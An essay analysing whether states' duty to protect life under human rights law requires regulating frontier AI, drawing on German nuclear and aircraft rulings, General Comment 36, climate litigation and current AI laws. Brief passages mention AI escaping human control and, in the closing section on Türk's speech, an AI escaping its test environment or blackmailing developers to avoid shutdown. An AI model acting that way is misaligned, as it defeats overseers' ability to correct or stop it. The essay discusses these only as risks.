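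Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). The Act allowed a licence only if the operator had taken every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". It permitted a plant even if the operator could not exclude future damage with absolute certainty, but not a plant that would cause damage.

In the headnotes to its decision, the Federal Constitutional Court (1978) reasoned that rules excluding every danger to basic rights would overlook the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost any state licence for technology. It therefore did not demand certainty. It said that an assessment based on practical reason was enough, and that all citizens had to bear the inescapable uncertainty that remained.

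A government could quote this in defence of AI only if it also accepted the conditions. The Federal Constitutional Court held that the probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and lower still the more serious the possible harm. The same principle applies in German safety law more generally. According to Marburger (1981), its concept of danger combines the likelihood and extent of harm, so in exceptional cases even a remote possibility of harm counts as a danger.

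Residual risk is therefore the risk that remains after the best protection science can offer. If a company keeps the weights of a dangerous model on badly protected computers, the risk of theft isn't residual, because the company knows how to reduce it. A state that relies on voluntary commitments can't call all the remaining danger residual, because it has never required the precautions that would show how much of it is unavoidable.

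The German standard was also the strictest of three that the Court compared. A law can refer to generally recognised technical rules, so officials follow the majority view among practising engineers and lag behind new technology. It can refer to the state of the art, which need not be generally accepted. Or it can refer to existing scientific knowledge, as the Atomic Energy Act did. The Court held that under this last standard the authority must refuse a licence if a precaution is scientifically necessary but engineers cannot yet build it.

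This would be a strict rule for AI. If researchers agreed that a system above some level of ability needed a reliable shutdown method, and nobody had one, a developer could not get a licence by showing that it had done as well as its competitors.

But AI researchers disagree about much of this, and a standard based on scientific knowledge is less useful when scientists are divided. Reactor engineers could at least list the parts that might fail. The Court left such disputes to parliament and the government, because judges had no legal criteria for settling them and should not substitute their own assessment. This deference is probably the most useful part of *Kalkar* for a government that permits AI development, since the government could side with the more optimistic experts without a court overruling it.

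The Court gave politicians this freedom because they had made a decision. Permitting nuclear power affected citizens so deeply that only the legislature could do it. Every state body then had to make every effort to recognise dangers in time, and the legislature might have to reconsider if events undermined its original decision. Most countries have never made such a decision about frontier AI, which is legal there because nobody has forbidden it. People don't need parliament's permission to write software, but a parliament that has never considered the danger can hardly ask judges to respect its assessment of it. This reasoning comes from German constitutional law, but the duty in General Comment 36 to set up a legal framework supports the same conclusion.

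*Kalkar* also shows that a state can give permission in stages. The Court treated the reactor as a prototype and did not expect a decision on industrial use before the 1990s. According to *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, the builders finished the plant in 1985, but by then the state's governing party had turned against nuclear power. The plant never received an operating licence, and the project ended in March 1991 without a decision on industrial use. A state could similarly permit the training of a model without permitting its release, though separate permits would not help if the danger arose during training.

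### Lives that AI might save

Delaying AI could cost the lives of patients whom new treatments would have saved. People worried about extinction have an arithmetical reply. If AI had a 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people on Earth, the calculation would be:

**1% × 8.2 billion = 82 million expected deaths**

That is roughly the population of Germany, and it seems to outweigh any likely number of cures. But a government considering a particular restriction needs to know how far the restriction would reduce the danger, which this figure doesn't show.

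Suppose that AI development would save a million lives a year and that a two-year moratorium would delay all of those benefits. Two million people would then die whom AI would have saved. To save more people than that, the moratorium would have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than about 0.024 percentage points, or one in 4,100. If AI would save ten million lives a year, the reduction would have to be ten times as large. In both cases, people would favour the moratorium if they expected researchers to use the two years to make AI much safer, and oppose it if they thought the same danger would return afterwards. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

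Even with reliable numbers, the right to life may not allow a state to justify deaths by counting the lives saved. After the attacks of September 2001, Germany passed a law that let its armed forces shoot down a hijacked aircraft if the hijackers meant to use it to kill people. Comparing the number of deaths seems to support the law, because the passengers would probably die anyway and shooting down the aircraft could save thousands of people on the ground.

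The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) struck the power down and held that using it against a plane with innocent people on board would violate their right to life and their dignity. The state would be treating the passengers as objects by killing them to save others. The Court rejected the idea that passengers consent to this by boarding a plane. It also rejected the argument that they were doomed anyway, holding that a life has the same protection however little of it is left. And it doubted that ministers would know the facts in time. The German pilots' association had warned that an order to shoot might come too early and rest on speculation about the hijackers' aims. These objections did not apply to an unmanned aircraft or to one carrying only attackers, but the whole power was void because the constitution did not give the federal parliament authority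 to create it.

A state deciding whether to permit AI can weigh the lives AI's cures might save against the lives AI might endanger. By permitting AI, the state does not select anybody to kill, and it doesn't need anyone's death to achieve its purpose. The same court had accepted a reactor that might one day kill people living nearby. A city that lets ambulances break the speed limit can reasonably compare the patients they save with the pedestrians they may hit, though it could never let a surgeon kill one patient to give his organs to five others. Patients who die during a moratorium are not being used as a means either, so a state can count their deaths without treating anybody as an object.

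The Covenant is also less clear than the German constitution about whether a state may shoot down a hijacked aircraft. Paragraph 12 of General Comment 36 allows intentional killing if it is strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat. Read alone, that could even permit killing the passengers, although a killing must also be reasonable and proportionate.

Two of the German court's points still count against a careless defence of AI. People who use a chatbot have not agreed to a risk of extinction, any more than passengers agree to be shot down. The court also rejected the claim that the passengers were doomed anyway. A state would make the same mistake if it discounted people's lives on the ground that most people alive today will otherwise die of diseases that AI might cure, and so have little to lose from a gamble.

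Extinction risk can be discussed without adding up lives, because a 1% chance that AI kills everybody is a 1% chance of death for each person. A healthy woman of twenty might find that risk outrageous, while a man dying of cancer might gladly accept it for a reasonable hope of a cure. A surgeon can offer an operation with the same risk because the patient decides whether to have it. A parliament that permits AI development decides for the woman, the man, and people abroad who cannot vote in its elections.

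The lives AI could save are a stronger argument against a long moratorium than against a short safety check, since even a person with cancer has some interest in not being killed by the model that finds a cure.

States have a wide margin in deciding how to protect life, but the Federal Constitutional Court said that this margin can narrow to a single measure if nothing else would protect people effectively. If good evidence showed that only a halt could prevent a catastrophe, a government would need far more than the hope of future cures to justify letting development continue.

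### Rivals

A government may agree that frontier AI is dangerous and still argue that its own restraint would achieve nothing, because a rival country would build the same systems. Some versions of this argument are much better than others.

A state's simplest argument is that restricting AI development would save nobody. Switzerland made a similar argument about its small share of greenhouse gases, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected it in a 2024 climate case. A claimant only has to prove that reasonable measures had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the damage, not that they would have prevented the harm. An AI law could meet that test fairly easily in a country with several leading laboratories, but it would be harder in a country with one small laboratory years behind the leaders.

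The argument also doesn't justify carelessness at home. If a terrorist might steal a dangerous model from a laboratory in California, better security there reduces that danger, whatever laboratories in other countries are doing. Paragraph 22 of General Comment 36 also requires states to ensure that activities in their territory respect the lives of people abroad when the effect on them is direct and reasonably foreseeable, so a government can't treat foreigners' deaths as the rival's responsibility.

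A better version of the argument is that a careful country should stay ahead of a careless one. If the careful country stopped, the first system capable of escaping human control might come from a laboratory that had hardly tested it. That risk could justify refusing a unilateral moratorium. But a government that relies on this argument has to actually be more careful than its rival, which means enforcing rules that the rival doesn't. It also has to keep the model weights secure, because the rival could catch up by stealing them.

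Governments on both sides can use this argument at once, each citing the other's progress to justify its own. Druzin and colleagues describe this contest between American and Chinese developers and answer it with a duty to cooperate. In a 2001 dispute over a British nuclear fuel plant, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that "prudence and caution" required Ireland and Britain to exchange information about the risks and devise ways to deal with them. That case concerned the sea and involved two friendly neighbours, so it is modest support for an AI agreement between rivals.

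Paragraph 66 of General Comment 36 refers to states' obligation to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith, and paragraph 70 says that a state might fail in its duty to protect life if it doesn't take all reasonable measures to settle international disputes peacefully. Neither paragraph mentions technological competition, but they suggest that a state which cites a rival's AI development to justify permitting its own should be able to show that it has tried to reach an agreement. A government whose serious offer of mutual inspections had been refused would have a much stronger case for permitting development to continue than one that had never made one.

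The most serious version of the argument concerns national survival. A government might claim that falling behind would leave the country defenceless against an enemy with better AI, and that its citizens must accept some danger for the sake of the community. In the aircraft case, the German court left open whether people could ever have a duty to sacrifice their lives to save society from an attack meant to destroy it. It did not have to decide, because even a politically motivated hijacking does not threaten the state's existence. A rival's lead in chatbots does not threaten it either. A system that could disable the country's defences might, but that would support a tightly controlled defence programme, not a general freedom for companies to release what they like.

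### The burden on the state

Under paragraph 21 of General Comment 36, the duty to protect life does not require measures that would impose disproportionate burdens on the state. A government could use this as a defence without claiming that AI is safe.

The defence is weak against a demand for inspections, since few companies can train a frontier model and a fairly small team could supervise them. Suppose a regulator cost €1 billion and reduced the chance of a disaster that would kill ten million people by 0.1 percentage points. It would save 10,000 lives in expectation, at €100,000 each. Many governments spend more than that per life saved on road safety.

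A lack of resources can limit the duty to protect life to some extent. In paragraph 25, the Committee forbids states to cite a lack of money when they fail to protect prisoners, to whom they owe a heightened duty of care. That rule would be unnecessary if a lack of money could never limit the duty. A poor country that could not afford to test frontier models might reasonably depend on another country's results, but the rich countries that host most of the leading laboratories do not have that excuse.

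A moratorium would burden a state more, by reducing tax revenue and perhaps weakening its defences. The state might also have to pay compensation, as Germany did when it abandoned nuclear power. In 2002 Germany had capped the amount of electricity each nuclear power station could still produce. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, a new law set closing dates. OGEL's *E.ON Kernkraft GmbH, RWE Power AG, Kernkraftwerk Krümmel GmbH & Co. oHG* (2016) reports that the German court upheld most of that law and accepted that the legislature could act on Fukushima without new evidence that German reactors were dangerous.

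But the Federal Constitutional Court (2016) found the law unreasonable where it stopped two of the companies from using up substantial parts of their 2002 allotments. The court held that investors are entitled, under certain conditions, to rely on the law staying as it is. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the energy companies about €2.4 billion.

AI companies have invested far more than that in data centres. The longer a government encourages them to invest without conditions, the more it may have to pay if it changes its policy. It would be perverse to let a state allow this burden to grow for years and then use it as a reason for failing to protect people. A government that wants to permit AI and still be able to change its policy should state in the law from the beginning that it may restrict or withdraw permission if the evidence changes. Investors could then hardly claim that they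 had relied on unconditional permission.

### Whether losing control is inherently disproportionate

Each of these justifications holds only if a state may accept some chance of a catastrophe. Druzin and colleagues seem to deny that it may. They ask whether deaths caused by AI would be proportionate to a legitimate aim such as medical research or national defence. They answer that no aim could justify humanity losing control of the technology and bringing about its own extinction, which they call inherently disproportionate.

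Hardly anyone would dispute that an AI catastrophe would be out of proportion to the benefits of AI development. The objection is that a state permitting development accepts only a risk of catastrophe, and the severity of a catastrophe does not show that a small risk of it is disproportionate. Two hundred deaths in a plane crash are out of all proportion to two hundred holidays, yet few people think air travel violates the right to life. Whether a state is right to allow flying depends on how often planes crash, what people gain from flying and whether better maintenance would prevent crashes. Alexy's weight formula allows for uncertainty about a danger by giving it less weight when the evidence for it is weak.

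The three lawyers could reply that extinction is different, because survivors of a plane crash can investigate it and build safer planes. After extinction, no one would be left to learn from it or to enjoy the benefits that were supposed to justify the risk. This is a good reason to demand much better odds for AI than for a plane, and it fits the rule in *Kalkar* that the acceptable probability falls as the harm becomes graver. But the court did not let that probability fall to zero, even for a plutonium-fueled reactor, since a state that insisted on zero could permit almost nothing.

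The probability of extinction might have to be very low for a state to justify permitting AI development. A one-in-10,000 chance each year amounts to 820,000 expected deaths a year, and a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,200. Both figures are lower than the roughly 1.2 million people who die on the world's roads each year. Governments accept the road deaths because people need to travel, though they also require brakes and driving tests. Many people would accept neither chance of extinction, because extinction would also prevent everything that future people might have done. No one can currently show whether the actual risk is above or below either level.

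The argument also has a legal limit, which appears in the part of the article about the prohibition on taking life. As the lawyers acknowledge, this prohibition binds states and not private companies. It would apply to a system that a defence ministry had built. For a company's model, a claimant would normally have to rely on the duty to protect, under which the question is whether the state took reasonable measures.

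Their definition of arbitrary killing supports a more useful argument than the one they make. Under that definition, taking life can also be arbitrary if it was unnecessary because less harmful means were available. If a government's own laboratory skipped a test that would have revealed a dangerous flaw, the resulting deaths would be unnecessary even if the odds against them had been a million to one. A claimant could argue this without estimating the chance of extinction or proving that AI's benefits were too small.

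The three lawyers say that the disproportionality of extinction supports a need for precautionary measures, not that every decision to permit AI is unlawful. The claim about precaution is sound, but it gives a reason for licences and inspections without showing that a state must prohibit the AI development it licenses.

### What current laws require

Druzin and colleagues surveyed AI regulation in early 2025 and concluded that no existing scheme dealt with the existential threat. There is more law now, particularly in the European Union.

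The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The three lawyers write that the Act does not directly confront extinction, and its list of duties does not mention the word. But its preamble includes help with weapons and problems of human control among the risks developers should consider.

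The EU AI Act comes fairly close to what the duty to protect life requires. Its rules are binding and continue to apply after a model goes on sale, and a public authority can stop a dangerous product. Its main weakness is timing, because a developer has to notify the Commission about a very large model but does not need approval to train it, and the Act mainly covers models placed on the European market. If a company used a dangerous model only inside its own laboratory, the Commission might have little power over it. Member states would then have to fill the gap, because they have joined the Covenant and the EU has not.

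American law relies more on disclosure. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm, and to take reasonable care to prevent that harm. A narrower California law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

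These laws give officials warnings they might not otherwise get, and a company that publishes a false safety plan can face a penalty. But they mostly let each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. A company could comply by honestly describing a weak plan and following it exactly. The German rule for reactors was stricter, because the operator had to meet a scientific standard rather than its own. The Covenant applies to every part of a federal country, so the United States can count state laws towards its duty, but it can't blame California or New York for gaps in those laws.

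President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

A government could defend the accord by pointing out that General Comment 36 requires "appropriate laws or other measures", so not every measure has to be a law. An honest auditor with full access to a model might also protect people better than a badly staffed regulator. But if the auditor warned that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen and the company released it anyway, the accord would give officials no power to intervene. They would have to look for another law that happened to apply, as they did when they used export controls against Fable 5, and they might not find one before the company had published the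 weights.

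## Who can hold a state to these standards

A government that fails to protect life may never have to defend itself before a court or committee. Whether it does depends first on which treaties it has joined, and the two countries that lead in AI have accepted very little outside scrutiny.

### What the United States and China have accepted

The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992, so article 6, which protects the right to life, binds it. But it has not joined the First Optional Protocol, a separate treaty that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee about states that have joined it. When it ratified the Covenant, the United States also declared that the main articles were not "self-executing", which means that nobody can sue on them in an American court unless Congress passes a law allowing it. An American who thinks the government has neglected the danger from AI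 therefore can't bring a claim under the Covenant, either in an American court or before the Committee.

China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. A country that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose while deciding whether to ratify, but this hardly obliges China to supervise its AI laboratories. The Covenant does apply in Hong Kong and Macau, where Britain and Portugal had extended it before handing the territories over to China.

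Some countries with smaller AI industries are more exposed to complaints.

| Country | Party to the Covenant | Accepts individual complaints to the Committee | Under the European Court of Human Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | No | No |
| China | Signed only | No | No |
| Britain | Yes | No | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | No |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | No |

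Customary law applies even without a treaty, so it fills part of the gap. Lawyers widely accept that it forbids states to kill people arbitrarily, and the UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36 refers to "peremptory" obligations in article 6 (paragraph 68). It is much less clear whether customary law also requires a state to protect its own people from a private company.

Under an older customary rule, a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. In 1946, British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949 because Albania must have known about the mines and had warned nobody. If China knew that a laboratory on its territory was about to release a model that could disable foreign power grids, its neighbours could rely on this rule. But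 they would have trouble bringing a case, because the Court hears disputes only between states that have consented, and neither China nor the United States accepts its general jurisdiction.

### People in other countries

A model trained in California could kill people in Kenya. Paragraph 22 of General Comment 36 protects them too, if the impact on their lives is "direct and reasonably foreseeable". They come under the state's jurisdiction through paragraph 63, which covers everyone over whose "enjoyment of the right to life" the state exercises power or effective control.

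Under this wording, the state does not need to control the person. If the American government can decide whether a company releases a model, it arguably has power over the life of a Kenyan whom the model would endanger. The requirement that the impact be direct is harder to meet. An AI agent that shut down a hospital in Nairobi would probably meet it. A model that helped a terrorist make a pathogen is a less certain case, because the terrorist would have to make his own decisions and do a great deal of work before anyone died.

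The United States rejects this reading of the Covenant. In article 2, a state promises to ensure rights to individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and American lawyers have long argued that "and" means a person must meet both conditions. The government repeated this argument in its 2017 comments on the draft of General Comment 36. Israel has also denied that the Covenant applies outside its territory. The International Court of Justice rejected that argument in its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall that Israel was building in the occupied West Bank. Israeli soldiers controlled the area where the wall stood, however, while paragraph 22 would cover a Kenyan who had never met an American official.

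The Committee has partly applied its own view. In October 2013, people on a sinking boat in the Mediterranean telephoned the Italian rescue centre, which referred them to Malta because they were in the Maltese search area. An Italian navy ship was nearby, but it arrived too late, and more than 200 people died. In a decision published in 2021, the Committee held that the passengers had been subject to Italy's jurisdiction because its handling of the calls had affected them directly and foreseeably. Several members disagreed, and even the majority relied on contact between officials and particular people in danger. A regulator in Washington has no such contact with everybody a model might kill.

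A complaint against Canada is closer to one that might be brought over an AI company. Palestinian villagers complained that two companies registered in Quebec were building homes for Israeli settlers on the villagers' land. The Committee accepted in 2017 that a state may sometimes have to ensure that its companies respect rights abroad. But it refused to examine the complaint further, because the villagers had not sufficiently shown how Canada's duties were linked to the companies' actions. Someone complaining about an AI model would also have to show such a link, and the state where the company is based may hold most of the evidence.

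The European Court of Human Rights is stricter about who can bring a claim. Six young people in Portugal sued their own country and 32 others over greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2024 the Court dismissed the claims against the other 32 states because the applicants were not within their jurisdiction. It did not accept that a state has jurisdiction over people abroad merely because its decisions affect their lives and health, since states would then have duties to people almost anywhere in the world. Someone in Portugal who sued Britain over an AI laboratory in London would presumably lose for the same reason.

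The Court's concern is reasonable for duties that grow with the number of people they cover, such as providing medical care. It is less persuasive for dangerous technology, because inspecting a laboratory costs the same whether the inspection protects one city or the whole world. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights came closer to the Committee's view in its 2017 opinion on the environment, which held that people harmed across a border can come under the jurisdiction of the state that controls the activity causing the harm.

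Paragraph 63 also restates the rule that states must not aid or assist others in violating the right to life. This could matter to countries that supply chips or chipmaking machines, and some of those countries accept individual complaints. But to break the rule, a supplier country would have to know a good deal about what its customer intended, and selling chips is usually harmless.

### Proving that the danger is personal

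Even in a country that accepts complaints, a person can complain only if they claim to be a victim of a violation. This rule stops people from using the Committee to challenge a policy just because they dislike it. Three complaints about nuclear technology show how the rule applies when a danger threatens many people.

In *E.H.P. v. Canada*, decided in 1982, a woman from Port Hope, an Ontario town of about 10,000 people, complained to the UN Human Rights Committee about roughly 200,000 tons of radioactive waste that a state-owned refinery had left there. She acted for herself, for residents who had authorised her and for future generations. The Committee said that the complaint raised serious issues about the duty to protect life. It let her act for the living residents and treated the mention of future generations as a way of stressing the matter's importance. It rejected the complaint because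 she had not first tried the Canadian courts.

Unlike the residents of Port Hope, who lived beside the waste, the complainants in *Bordes and Temeharo v. France* (1996) lived in Tahiti, about 1,200 kilometres from the atolls where France had resumed underground nuclear tests. They feared that the explosions would release radiation and crack the rock, which could eventually lead to a catastrophic accident. The Committee required them to show that the tests had already affected their rights or were about to. It held that they had not shown a real threat to their lives. It noted that even scientists in the field strongly disagreed about the danger to the atolls, and it could not determine who was right.

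A government would quote *Bordes* against a complaint about loss of control over AI. The scientists in that case at least had rock samples and earlier test results to argue about, while AI researchers disagree about systems nobody has built.

*Aalbersberg v. Netherlands* (2006) is even less helpful. More than 2,000 Dutch citizens complained that their government and courts regarded the use of nuclear weapons as potentially lawful. Nuclear war could kill them and everyone else in the country, but the Committee rejected the complaint because the policy did not put any of them individually under an existing or imminent threat to life.

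Applied to AI, the rule perversely makes a risk harder to complain about the more widely people share it. A family whose child dies because an AI system disables one hospital can complain, but no family can easily complain about a danger that threatens all families equally, because it is hard for any of them to show that it affects them in particular.

A defender of the rule would say that parliament should deal with dangers everyone shares, because everyone has a vote, and that a committee of part-time experts is badly placed to choose a country's defence or AI policy. That is a good argument when the voters are the people at risk, but people abroad, children and future generations can't vote out the government that permits the danger.

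The victim requirement also makes the Siracusa conditions easier to invoke than the duty to protect life. If a state forbids a researcher to publish a model's weights, she is clearly a victim because the ban applies to her now. If her country accepts complaints and she has already lost at home, she can argue that the ban fails the Siracusa conditions. Someone who thinks the state should have banned the same model may never get a hearing. A government is therefore more likely to face a human rights claim for restricting AI than for failing to restrict it, which gives officials a reason to do nothing.

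The Committee has relaxed the rule somewhat in climate cases. It examined both island complaints, from Kiribati and the Torres Strait, although the worst harm was years away. But salt water was already ruining the complainants' crops. The best complainant in an AI case would likewise be someone particularly exposed, such as a patient in a hospital that AI agents had already attacked. She could ask the Committee to find that her government had supervised the developer badly, though not to stop an entire industry.

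### The Swiss climate case

*Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz*, which the European Court decided in April 2024, seems to offer a way round the difficulty. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, and four of its members individually, complained that their government was doing too little about climate change. Heatwaves kill older women at a higher rate than most other people.

The Court rejected the four women's claims because they had not met the very high threshold for individuals, who must show that climate change exposes them to particularly intense harm and that they have a pressing need for protection. But it let the association sue without requiring any member to qualify as a victim herself. An association must be lawfully established, exist to defend people's rights against climate change, and genuinely represent those whom climate change threatens. The association won,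 mainly on the right to private and family life. The Court chose not to decide separately whether Switzerland had also violated the right to life.

Several of its reasons would apply to AI. Climate change is complicated, so an association may be the only practical way for ordinary people to gather the evidence. Delay may also cause irreversible harm to people who are too young to influence the decision. A London group worried about Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters there, could make both points about AI.

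It would, however, have to explain why the toxic waste case does not apply. In *Cannavacciuolo*, nine months later, several associations sued Italy alongside residents, and the Court refused to hear the associations because it regarded its more generous rule as a response to the special features of climate change. If pollution that was already making people ill did not qualify for that rule, a court would probably not extend it to a danger that many experts doubt. The residents could more easily show that they were victims because Italy had drawn up an official list of polluted municipalities. The Court accepted those who lived in the listed municipalities and turned away those who lived elsewhere. No government could draw up such a list for an AI system that might copy itself anywhere.

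The Swiss case does not help associations before the Human Rights Committee either. Only individuals can complain to the Committee, so an association can assist its members but cannot complain in their place.

### Claims in national courts

International bodies normally require people to use their national courts first, and some of those courts accept such claims more readily. In a 2021 climate case, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took almost the opposite view to *Aalbersberg*, holding that a danger can affect someone's own rights even if it also affects very many other people. The claimant must still explain how the harm would happen, which the opponent of the CERN collider had failed to do. Dutch law lets foundations sue in the public interest, and in 2019 one of them, Urgenda, persuaded the Dutch Supreme Court that the rights to life and family life required the state to cut emissions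 faster.

Neither country hosts a leading frontier developer. Most are in the United States, where the law is much less favourable. The Supreme Court decided in 1989 that the constitution generally does not oblige the state to protect people from private violence. In that case, social workers had received repeated warnings about a father who then beat his small son so badly that the boy suffered permanent brain damage. If the constitution did not require officials to protect that boy, it is hard to see how it could require them to protect everyone from an AI company.

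The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights can also examine petitions against the United States under a 1948 declaration. In 1999, police in Colorado did not enforce Jessica Lenahan's restraining order against the father of her three daughters after he took them, and the girls died. Lenahan lost in the Supreme Court, then petitioned the Commission, which found in 2011 that the United States had failed to protect the girls' lives. Somebody could bring a similar petition about AI, but the United States does not consider the declaration binding, and Lenahan's daughters were identified children in immediate danger. In 2006 the Commission declined to take up a petition from Inuit people about global warming.

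Chinese courts cannot strike down a law for violating the constitution, so a challenge there would have even less chance.

People who blame AI for a death can more easily sue the company that made it than the state. In August 2025, the parents of a California teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Such a case can expose a developer's internal documents and may force it to change a product. But it concerns what the company owed one user, and the judge does not have to decide whether the state supervised the company properly.

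### Routes that need no victim

When the Human Rights Committee examines a state's regular report, it can ask about any danger to life without waiting for a complaint. Campaigners can send it information and suggest questions. The Committee could, for instance, ask the United States which official has the power to stop the release of a model that helps people make pathogens. This review is probably the best legal route for a danger that everyone shares, but it is slow and produces only recommendations. The Committee works on an eight-year cycle and last questioned an American delegation in October 2023. China reports only on Hong Kong and Macau.

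The reporting system is also short of money. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said in a September 2026 speech that chronic underfunding and a cash crisis were endangering the work of treaty committees (UN Office at Geneva, *HRC 63*, transcript, 2026).

China does undergo the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments question one another about human rights at the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states separate from the Committee. Other countries can ask China about AI there even though China hasn't ratified the Covenant. They can't question the United States there for now. GCHRAGD's *Oral Update by High Commissioner Volker Turk* (2025), a summary of an earlier speech, records Turk's regret that the United States had withdrawn from both the Council and the review.

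The United States has accepted a procedure for complaints between states, so any other government that has accepted it could complain to the Committee that Washington was neglecting foreseeable threats from AI companies. That government would not need to find a victim. But no government has used the procedure in more than four decades, presumably because governments dislike accusing allies and expect to be accused in return.

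An advisory opinion might be more realistic. The UN General Assembly can put a legal question to the International Court of Justice by majority vote, and neither the United States nor China can veto it. The Court's 2025 opinion on climate change came about this way. A small country could propose a question about what states must do to prevent mass deaths from AI.

The Court might avoid the hardest part of a question about AI, especially if governments argued that their national survival depended on staying ahead. It did this in 1996, when the General Assembly asked about the legality of nuclear weapons. The judges accepted that the right to life continues to apply in war, but they could not decide the most important part of the question, whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful if a state's survival were at stake. The Court refused to answer a similar question from WHO because the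 subject fell outside the organisation's work. The climate opinion also took more than two years to deliver, long enough for developers to replace their models several times.

### Türk's warning

Political pressure can work faster than a court. In his speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September, Türk said he shared the concerns of industry insiders that "advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity". In the UNOG transcript, he adds that an AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. He called for "cast iron guarantees" of safety, independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry. At a minimum, he wanted the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains to agree on red lines. UNOG's edited version, *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Global Update*, includes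 the demand for red lines but omits the sentence on existential risk.

Türk did not say where the red lines should be. A rule against releasing any model that has escaped a test environment would be very different from a rule against training models above some level of ability. His office also described the dangers in milder terms than "existential risk" suggests. It mentioned disruption to services, communications and democratic systems, according to Farge's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*.

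A week later he sent an open letter to governments and AI developers. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports that he called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" and wrote that the few states hosting leading frontier companies had "a particular obligation" to make them act responsibly and hold them accountable. He wanted companies to report serious incidents and carry out human rights due diligence, and governments to verify what AI systems can do. He named the right to life among the rights under threat. According to The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*, he asked states and companies to base the governance of frontier models on international human rights law.

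The High Commissioner cannot give states orders, and his view of the law does not bind the Committee. A claimant could still cite his letter as evidence that governments had been warned, as in the Istanbul and Caucasus cases. But the letter was much vaguer than the experts' report on the rubbish tip, so a claimant would do better to rely mainly on a developer's own test results and use the letter as support.

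His influence is probably weakest in the United States and Russia, where it would be most useful. Michael West Media's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026) reports that both countries opposed the second term he won in July.

The UN Security Council could do more, because its decisions can bind every member state. In 2004 it required all states to adopt laws to stop terrorists from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, whatever treaties they had joined. A similar resolution could require states to license frontier models or protect their weights. On 23 September 2026, AI developers urged the Council to set safety standards, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*. But the United States and China each have a veto, so the Council could impose such a duty on them only if neither used it.
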